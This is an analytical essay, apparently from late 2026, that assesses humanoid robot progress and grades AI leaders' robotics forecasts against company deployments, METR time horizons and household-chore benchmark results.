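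Hyundai's dates are easier to keep than most because it owns both the robot maker and the factory. It can put Atlas to work in 2028 even if the robots cost more than the workers they replace. An outside customer such as GXO has less reason to accept that extra cost.

### Robots for the home

In February 2025, Adcock brought Figure's home tests forward by two years. EMARKETER's *Figure AI to start testing humanoid robots in homes* quotes him as saying that the company's AI, Helix, was "advancing faster than any of us anticipated". That fall, Figure showed a new robot, Figure 03, which kept dropping laundry when TIME journalists visited. Adcock admitted that it wasn't ready for homes but hoped it would be by 2026, as eWeek's *Is Figure 03 the ‘Model T’ moment for robots?* reported.

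Metatrends' *Figure’s General Purpose Robot* gives Adcock's revised plan. Figure would put a few robots in homes in 2026 and count how often a person had to step in. It would then expand to tens, hundreds and thousands of robots in 2027 and 2028. Adcock had earlier moved the home tests up, and the revised plan delayed them by a year, but they were still ahead of Figure's original schedule.

In a May 2026 interview quoted in *Figure CEO Says Humanoid Robots Could Soon Enter Homes* (2026), Adcock said that households would be able to lease the robot for something like $600 a month in the "near term". He wanted it to do the laundry and dishes every day and tidy the house several times a day. He gave no date, so his timeline is as vague as any the lab leaders have given.

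1X has made more specific promises. In October 2025 it let customers pay $20,000 for one of the first robots, with delivery in 2026, or subscribe for $499 a month and get one later, according to Robotics 24/7's *1X announces NEO consumer-ready humanoid robot pre-order details, with $200 deposit*. By spring 2026 the company had started full production in California and still planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*.

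The website Live in the Future reports that 1X took 10,000 orders in five days and counts them as $200 million in committed revenue. If each customer paid only the deposit, 1X had collected about $2 million. The rest depends on whether customers still want the robot when it is ready.

1X can ship NEO before its AI is good enough because 1X employees can control the robot remotely. NEO should be able to open doors, fetch things and turn off the lights from the first day, according to The Robot Report. For chores it hasn't learned, an owner can book an employee, who wears a virtual-reality headset and sees the home through the robot's cameras.

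A year after NEO went on sale, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (Компьютерра, 2026) still described the robot as working under an operator's control. In July 2026, 1X showed NEO's new hands screwing in a light bulb and picking grapes. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) cites WIRED as reporting that engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them remotely.

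Live in the Future estimates that 10,000 NEOs would need $109.5 million worth of operators' time a year. That is about $11,000 per robot, almost twice the roughly $6,000 a subscriber would pay. The estimate is rough, but it suggests a way for outsiders to judge NEO's AI. If 1X can rent out thousands of robots at $499 a month without heavy losses, the AI must be doing most of the robots' work without operators.

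### Robots in warehouses

Agility has the longest commercial record of any humanoid maker. Its robot Digit has worked at a GXO warehouse in Georgia since 2024, moving plastic bins called totes from mobile robots onto a conveyor (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand*, 2026). Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes there, but neither company has published how long that took. Even if it took only one year, the average would be about 270 totes a day, or 90 for each of the three robots Agility lists at the site. A worker moving one tote a minute would move 90 in an hour and a half.

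Agility had to publish its accounts before it joined the Nasdaq on November 5, 2026. They show sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million for 2025, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $174,362, and Nexithon Technologies reports that none of it came from selling robots. Outsiders can't check Figure's or Boston Dynamics' finances the same way. Brianna Wessling wrote in The Robot Report in August that neither company had disclosed plans to sell shares to the public.

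Agility also advertises more than $300 million in orders for its next model, Digit 5. GeekWire found in the fine print that all the orders come from one undisclosed customer, whose three-year contract for 1,000 robots depends on Agility reaching certain milestones. Nexithon Technologies adds that the customer is a related party, meaning it has some other connection to Agility. So the contract is weaker evidence of demand than its size suggests.

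GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said that the company's humanoids haven't yet earned a return but that he expects one in a couple of years. Price may remain an obstacle. Agility plans to charge about $8,500 a month ($102,000 a year) for a Digit 5, about two and a half times what Forethought estimates an American manual worker earns. A Digit 5 would have to do the work of two or three people to save its user much money.

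Agility is also late in making robots that can share a space with people. According to ITPro's *Can robots work safely alongside humans?*, Johnson said in early 2025 that humans and humanoids would be able to work side by side that year. Digit 5, the model designed for this, should now reach selected customers in the first half of 2027.

Sales figures can also make robots look more useful than they are. Alex Zhou, founder of the Chinese robotics company LinkerBot, estimated in October that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, but that only a few thousand were doing any work. Most of the others were for entertainment. Factories now account for about half of Chinese demand, according to an HSBC analyst, though a robot bought for a factory may still be on trial.

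### How far off is a general-purpose robot?

Wang's forecast has become more cautious, even though Unitree's success gives him reason for optimism. Unitree leads the world in humanoid sales, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public* (2026). It is also profitable, and its revenue more than quadrupled in 2025 to about $247 million, according to Smartotics' *Unitree Robotics Files $610M IPO in Shanghai* (2026). In August 2025, Wang said robotics would have its ChatGPT moment within five years at the latest. On August 20, 2026, he said it would take two to three years at the fastest and five or even ten at the slowest. This moved his outer limit from 2030 to 2036.

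Wang said a robot would reach the "ChatGPT moment" when it could enter an unfamiliar home or other place and handle about 80% of tasks from spoken or written commands alone. *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from 'ChatGPT moment'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he called Unitree's robots less efficient than human workers and said they need retraining for every new task.

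Altman estimates two to three years, which is Wang's best case. They differ partly because they use different standards. A robot that the public could command remotely might meet Altman's standard but still be unable to function in a stranger's kitchen.

The founders of companies that build robot foundation models talk more like the lab leaders, because they sell a general ability rather than a machine. Karol Hausman heads Physical Intelligence, which he founded with Levine and others. Deepak Pathak's company, Skild AI, also aims to build one model that controls many kinds of robot. Levine has given the clearest date.

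In September 2025, Patel asked Levine when a robot would run a house as well as a human housekeeper. Levine first said it would probably take less than ten years. When Patel pressed him for a number, he said, "I think five is a good median," which means about September 2030. He described a robot whose owner would tell it once when to make dinner and do the laundry. It would then work for six months or a year, checking in every week about the shopping.

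Patel suggested that a robot able to do all this could also do most blue-collar work, but Levine said he didn't know enough about physical jobs to estimate what share of them robots could do. He expected robots to start with small tasks alongside people. A robot might make the coffee at first, for example, and only later run the coffee shop. We therefore shouldn't read 2030 as his date for robots matching people at physical work in general.

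Patel also asked whether five years would turn into 20, as it had for self-driving cars. Levine replied that AI was far better at making sense of its surroundings than in 2009, when Google started its car project. He said robots can also learn from their mistakes more safely than cars can, since a robot that folds a shirt badly can look at the result and try again. Language models, he added, now supply some common sense, such as what might happen to someone who walks past a "slippery floor" sign. His answer is good for housework but weaker for jobs such as nursing.

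Levine's date falls between early 2028 and early 2031, the range that Amodei's remark to Patel implies for capable robots. But Levine didn't assume that powerful AI would arrive first. He thought researchers already had roughly the right pieces and needed to put them together, though he warned that this can be as hard as inventing something new. He gave no date for AGI, so his estimate doesn't imply any particular lag.

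He also hoped that a robot would be doing something useful for real customers within one or two years, much sooner than the ten-year limit in the Japanese summary of the interview. This has arguably happened. By November 2026, Physical Intelligence's partners were using its models to fold laundry and pack orders, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). A newer model, π0.7, folded clothes with large industrial arms after learning to fold only on much smaller, hobby-grade ones. This supports the idea that one model can serve many robots.

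Turning that ability into a business is taking longer. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began letting other developers adapt its models to their own robots, and it acknowledged in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) that "deploying robots is challenging". Two weeks later, it was discussing a valuation of about $20 billion but still had no revenue, according to Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026).

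Levine's 2030 estimate seems to be his most recent with a date. He argued in a 2026 podcast that the hard problem had moved from controlling robots' bodies to teaching robots to make decisions, according to 机器之心's *宇树风波后，具身智能还值得相信吗？* (2026). Heater's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026), an interview from May, is mostly about collecting the right data and learning from it efficiently.

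### Do robot makers need AGI?

Most robot makers don't have to wait for AGI, because a robot that does one job well can sell without it. Levine told Patel that the more narrowly a company defines the job, the sooner it can put a robot to work. Nexithon Technologies describes two such robots from China. Aitu's robot separates pieces of fabric for sewing with a 97% success rate and should pay for itself in about 18 months. PIABOT's robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour trial and cut the time for one step in making seat-belt parts from 18 seconds to 12.9.

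Johnson makes the same distinction in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, where she says robots are doing tasks, not whole jobs. Digit can stack empty bins on a pallet, and people do the rest of the work.

Agility doesn't seem to have allowed for AGI in its published plans. The company expects to have deployed about 7,000 Digit 5s by 2030 and up to 25,000 by 2035. The total would roughly double every year until 2030 and then grow by about 29% a year. If Agility's managers shared Amodei's view that powerful AI will soon transform robotics, they would probably expect growth to speed up in the early 2030s, unless they thought rivals would take most of the market. Companies have legal reasons to be cautious when they address investors, so the plan may understate what the managers hope for. Even so, it is far smaller than the plan of Tesla, which is preparing to make a million Optimus robots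 a year.

Homes vary so much that Figure needs a robot with general skills, but it isn't waiting for someone else's AGI to supply them. In August 2026 it announced Index, a platform where people upload videos of themselves doing everyday tasks. 机器之心 reports that users in 108 countries had sent in more than 16 million videos in four months. Figure had paid them $15 million and planned to spend more than $1 billion on data and computing over the next year. If this works, capable home robots could arrive before AGI.

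### Who gains from an early date?

Most robot makers spend far more than they earn, so they need investors to believe in products that aren't ready. In 2025 Figure raised more than $1 billion at a $39 billion valuation. In Intel Capital's copy of the announcement, *Figure Exceeds $1B in Series C Funding at $39B Post-Money Valuation*, Adcock called Figure the market leader. Its valuation was about 15 times Agility's in its merger a year later. OODA Loop describes Johnson as "surprisingly measured" by comparison. The two companies differ in many ways, but investors have valued Figure's broad ambitions much more highly than Agility's longer record.

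Having plenty of money can also encourage a company to promise more. Sankaet Pathak, who runs the robot maker Foundation, says in Sacra's *Capital Shapes Early Humanoid Market* that its rival Figure has enough capital to target both factories and homes.

Wang could risk being cautious because Unitree was already making a profit. The day before his speech, its shares rose 460% in their first day of trading, valuing the company at $66 billion. They fell about 19% on the day he spoke. His forecast may not have contributed to the fall, since shares often drop after such a jump, but a company short of cash might not have taken that risk.

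Makers also suffer sooner than lab leaders when they miss a date. Their customers can switch to a competitor, and publicly traded makers have to report weak sales. Agility went public by merging with a shell company that had raised money to buy a private firm. The shell held about $420 million in September, but only $164 million was left after its shareholders had the chance to withdraw their money, according to *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker* (Rojas, 2026). Many shareholders withdraw from such deals whatever the company does, so this is only weak evidence of doubts about humanoids.

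A lab leader who doesn't sell robots loses little by being wrong about them. Claude subscriptions, for example, don't depend on Amodei's views on robotics. He therefore has less reason to exaggerate than Adcock, who sells robots, but also less reason to be careful.

This difference is shrinking as AI labs enter the robot business. OpenAI plans to build a humanoid, and Google DeepMind is putting Gemini into other companies' robots, as Rogers describes in *Google DeepMind wants to build an AI brain*. The Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot are starting to work on AI for robots, according to a Financial Times report summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. OpenAI will be competing with Figure and Physical Intelligence, two companies it has invested in. Figure ended its partnership with OpenAI in February 2025, the same month it introduced Helix, as Kowatek's *Figure will start ‘alpha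 testing’ its humanoid robot in the home* reports.

The rivalry gives each company a reason to play down what it doesn't sell. AI labs and robot model companies benefit if customers think the AI is the scarce part and any decent body will do. 1X benefits if customers think a safe body with good hands is worth buying now and the AI can improve later. Once OpenAI has a robot to sell, Altman will have to name a price and a delivery date, which will make his forecasts much easier to check.

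## How wide is the gap at the end of 2026, and which forecasts can be checked?

The best public AI models now succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. A leading robot system does almost as well on simulated household chores, but those take a person only about six minutes. Most of the lab leaders' forecasts about robots have deadlines in 2027 or later, and several are too vague to be proven wrong.

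### Computer work

The 27-hour figure is a time horizon, meaning that an AI succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled human 27 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) of the evaluator METR reported it on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. The new figure comes from a harder set of tasks whose answers METR can check.

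*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve that predicts the AI's success rate from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The AI usually works several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

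The pace of improvement is more certain than the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with different assumptions about how long tasks take humans, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62.

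Real jobs are also messier than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style time horizons with horizons from internal data at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. So AI hasn't yet matched people across all cognitive work, and by a strict definition the robotics lag hasn't started.

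### Household chores

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition for robot-control systems, is the closest equivalent for physical work. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a report by one of the entrants, describes the rules. In the 2026 edition, a simulated robot with a wheeled base and two arms attempts 100 chores, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. Its score for each chore is the fraction of the chore's conditions it meets. It may take up to 1.5 times as long as people did when they teleoperated the same robot.

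The robot gets most of its human help beforehand. The organizers supply 200 teleoperated demonstrations of each chore, about 1,950 hours in all, averaging just under six minutes per demonstration.

*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that fully completed 45% of 1,000 attempts and succeeded at least once on 88 of the 100 chores. Its average score was 0.64. The developers recorded these results themselves, using the challenge's public test cases. The system completed only 27% of attempts with a single model, compared with 41% with several models and 45% with the complete system. The 27% is the better guide to a general-purpose robot, which shouldn't need a different model for different chores.

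Progress has been fast. In 2025 the entry that *Openpi Comet* (2025) describes completed 22 of 50 chores and scored 0.25 in the competition itself. The best systems now score more than twice that, even though half the chores are new and the time limit is tighter.

Results vary widely from chore to chore. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) gives the runner-up's scores from three rounds of testing. Its robot made microwave popcorn in at least 90% of attempts in every round, but almost never managed to chop wood and never finished a pizza. When putting away toys, it met nearly 90% of the task's conditions but finished the whole job only 40% to 50% of the time.

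Some developers are trying to do without the demonstrations. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), AI agents write a program for each of six hard chores after practicing in simulation. The agents see pictures of someone completing the chore but get no record of the movements. *RoboHarness* (2026) puts a general AI model in control of the robot, though a person first writes a procedure for each chore.

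### Real robots

Tests on real robots mostly use shorter tasks, and a model's high score on one robot is weak evidence of how it will do on another. *RoboColosseum* (2026) compares several models on the same machines. On a small, cheap arm, the best model succeeded in 82% of attempts across five tasks, including 96% at stacking bowls. On a different arm, the same model closed a laptop in only 4% of attempts, while another model succeeded in 68%.

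Robots still have difficulty with soft materials. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026), a developer's report on its own robot, records 97 successes in 100 attempts at picking up objects and putting them down, but only 8 in 20 at lining a bin with a bag. With Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model, the same robot succeeded 95 times at the first task and 7 at the second, so the trouble with bags isn't limited to one company's AI.

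Unfamiliar surroundings also cause failures. *X2Real* (2026) tested four models on simulated tabletop tasks, and all four did worse when conditions differed from those in training. The paper's own model fell from 54% to 34%.

Robots are also slow. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) timed four publicly available models on a real robot arm and a person teleoperating the same arm. The best model took about seven times as long per operation as the person. Because the arm was the same, the difference must come from the AI and not the hardware. These results date from May, so newer models may be faster.

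### Can one scale cover both?

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), METR tried to put very different kinds of work on one scale by estimating time horizons on nine benchmarks. It used the same kind of curve as for software, which assumes that each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by a fixed factor. Where only an overall score was available, METR used the factor from its software tasks, about 1.8, and calculated which horizon would produce that score.

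METR needed a different method for self-driving. It counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task, and used owners' data on how far Teslas go between takeovers. If a driver takes over every 100 minutes on average, and takeovers are equally likely at any moment, the chance of driving *t* minutes without one is e^(−*t*/100). That chance falls to 50% at 69 minutes, which is the car's horizon.

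| Kind of work | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | About the same |
| Tesla self-driving | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

If software horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would grow about 47-fold in the 20 months Tesla's took to double. But Tesla may not represent physical AI in general. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but lacked the data to check. METR also had too few examples of work with short horizons to know whether such work would catch up or stagnate.

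Applying METR's shortcut to the BEHAVIOR results gives robots a horizon of about five minutes. At METR's earlier doubling times of four to seven months, software models, which reached an hour in March 2025, would have passed five minutes between early 2023 and early 2024. By that measure, robots are about three to four years behind today, but they could take more or less time than that to reach the level software models are at now.

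The estimate overstates what the robots can do, because developers could train them on 200 demonstrations of each chore. People also do chores faster by hand than by teleoperation, and using those shorter times would shorten the estimated horizon. According to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), even the longest chores in the 2025 challenge averaged 14 minutes, so the test includes nothing close to a day's work.

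It isn't clear that longer chores are harder for robots. Lining a bin takes a person well under a minute, yet robots usually fail at it. METR found that the length of a video barely affected how well AI answered questions about it. For robot-arm tasks, METR wanted more data to check whether length matters.

Equal steps on METR's scale aren't equally difficult, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that software tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If household chores followed the same pattern, robots could go from five-minute chores to half-hour ones with only a modest improvement. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues more generally that benchmark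 scores can rank AI systems but can't show how many times better one is than another.

### The lab leaders' forecasts

The table leaves out Musk. It also leaves out Suleyman and LeCun, who gave no date for robots.

| Who | Date made | Milestone | Date due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | May 2025 | Robots become a serious source of economic value | 2027 | Not yet due, but unlikely |
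| Altman | May 2025 | The "humanoid robots moment" | Not far off | No deadline |
| Altman | June 2025 | Robots can do tasks in the real world | 2027 ("may") | Too vague to fail |
| Altman | June 2025 | Reliable humanoids in daily life | Mid-2030 to mid-2035 | Not yet due |
| Hassabis | September 2025 to January 2026 | A breakthrough in robotics | Mid-2027 to January 2028 | Not yet due, and has no agreed test |
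| Sutskever | November 2025 | AI learns as well as a person | Late 2030 to late 2045 | Not yet due |
| Huang | January 5, 2026 | ChatGPT moment for robotics | "Here" or "nearly here" | True only if driverless cars count |
| Huang | January 6, 2026 | Humanoids match human ability | 2026 | Almost certain to miss |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | Prototypes with Boston Dynamics at work, starting in car manufacturing | About January 2027 | Due within weeks |
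| Hassabis | January 2026, updated in May | AGI, which he said in January includes working robots | 2029 to 2031 | Not yet due, and depends on the definition |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Physical work won't protect displaced workers for long | None | Too vague to fail |
| Amodei | February 2026 | AI revolutionizes robotics | A year or two after powerful AI, so early 2028 to early 2031 | Not yet due |
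| Huang | March 2026 | Robots are everywhere, or humanoids are reasonable products | Early 2029 to early 2031 | Not yet due |
| Altman | Second half of 2026 | Ordinary people can try a capable robot | About mid-2028 to late 2029 | Not yet due |
| Altman | September 2026 | OpenAI demonstrates a humanoid | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Altman | September 2026 | Robots on the streets | Some years after 2027 | No deadline |

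### What to look for in 2027 and 2028

Hassabis's forecast about prototypes is due first. It will have come true if a car factory confirms early in 2027 that DeepMind and Boston Dynamics have robots working there, even on trial. A laboratory video wouldn't be enough.

OpenAI's demonstration of a humanoid, due by the end of 2027, is just as easy to check. Altman's older forecast, that robots would produce serious economic value that year, needs evidence from customers, such as repeat orders for robots that work without remote operators. If robots can still compete with workers on price for less than 1% of job tasks at the end of 2027, the forecast will have failed by any reasonable standard.

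Hassabis never defined his breakthrough, so outsiders will have to choose a test. Wang Xingxing's is a good one. A robot passes if it can handle about 80% of tasks in an unfamiliar place from spoken or written commands. A weaker test would be whether a single model can complete most of the BEHAVIOR chores without demonstrations of each one. If models in January 2028 still succeed a third less often when their surroundings change, it will be hard to argue that the breakthrough has happened.

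Altman's forecast of a robot that anyone can try is specific enough to check, but it can't be proven wrong before the end of 2029. A website that let the public command a capable robot would fulfill it. If no company has announced such a service by the end of 2028, the forecast will look doubtful.

Amodei's remark is harder to test because his year or two starts when powerful AI arrives, and people may not agree on when that is. One possible marker is Patel's example of an AI as good as a human video editor with six months' experience. If an AI could do that and comparable office jobs by the end of 2027, Amodei's remark would imply capable robots by the end of 2029. General models that could run unfamiliar robots in 2028, at nearly the speed of a human teleoperator, would be strong evidence for his remark. It would count against his remark if AI had been doing whole office jobs for a year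 while robots were still several times slower than their teleoperators. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by then, the remark will remain untested.

Evidence from 2027 and 2028 can't settle the forecasts for 2029 and later, but it can make them more or less likely. The most useful figure for judging Huang's March forecast and Altman's forecast of reliable humanoids will be how many humanoids work around the public without a remote operator. For Sutskever's forecast, it will be how much practice a robot needs to learn a new chore. If a robot learned one in a few hours, as a teenager learns to drive, that would suggest his range of 5 to 20 years is too long. If robots still need hundreds of demonstrations of each chore, that would support his view that AI lacks a human-like way of learning.

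### How the leaders' digital forecasts fared

AI company leaders have a fairly good record on digital AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd found that anyone who read their "six months" as 6 to 18 months would have done pretty well.

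The lab leaders' forecasts look worse under strict grading. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled only five forecasts by August 15, and one had come true. The misses included Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code and Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. These results are compatible with Todd's assessment, because a forecast that comes true a few months late is a miss on the ledger but nearly right by his standard.

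Applying Todd's correction for digital forecasts to Amodei's lag would turn one to two years into one to six. There are reasons to doubt that this correction works for robots. The leaders' digital forecasts were about models that their own companies were building and they could try first, but Anthropic doesn't build robots. The leaders' few robot forecasts that have neared their deadlines have also done worse than their digital ones. Huang's forecast for 2026 looks wrong by years, Altman now promises less for 2027, and Musk's dates for Optimus have slipped repeatedly.

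Todd also scores forecasts of what AI can do separately from forecasts of its effects on the economy. AI reached 94% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, in September 2026, while Todd had expected 32% by the end of the year. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Forecasts of robots on the streets depend on both AI's abilities and its economic effects.

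The same record is a reason for caution about forecasts that robots will take decades. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. Robotics has had at least one smaller surprise like this, in how quickly Physical Intelligence's robots completed most of Holson's challenges.
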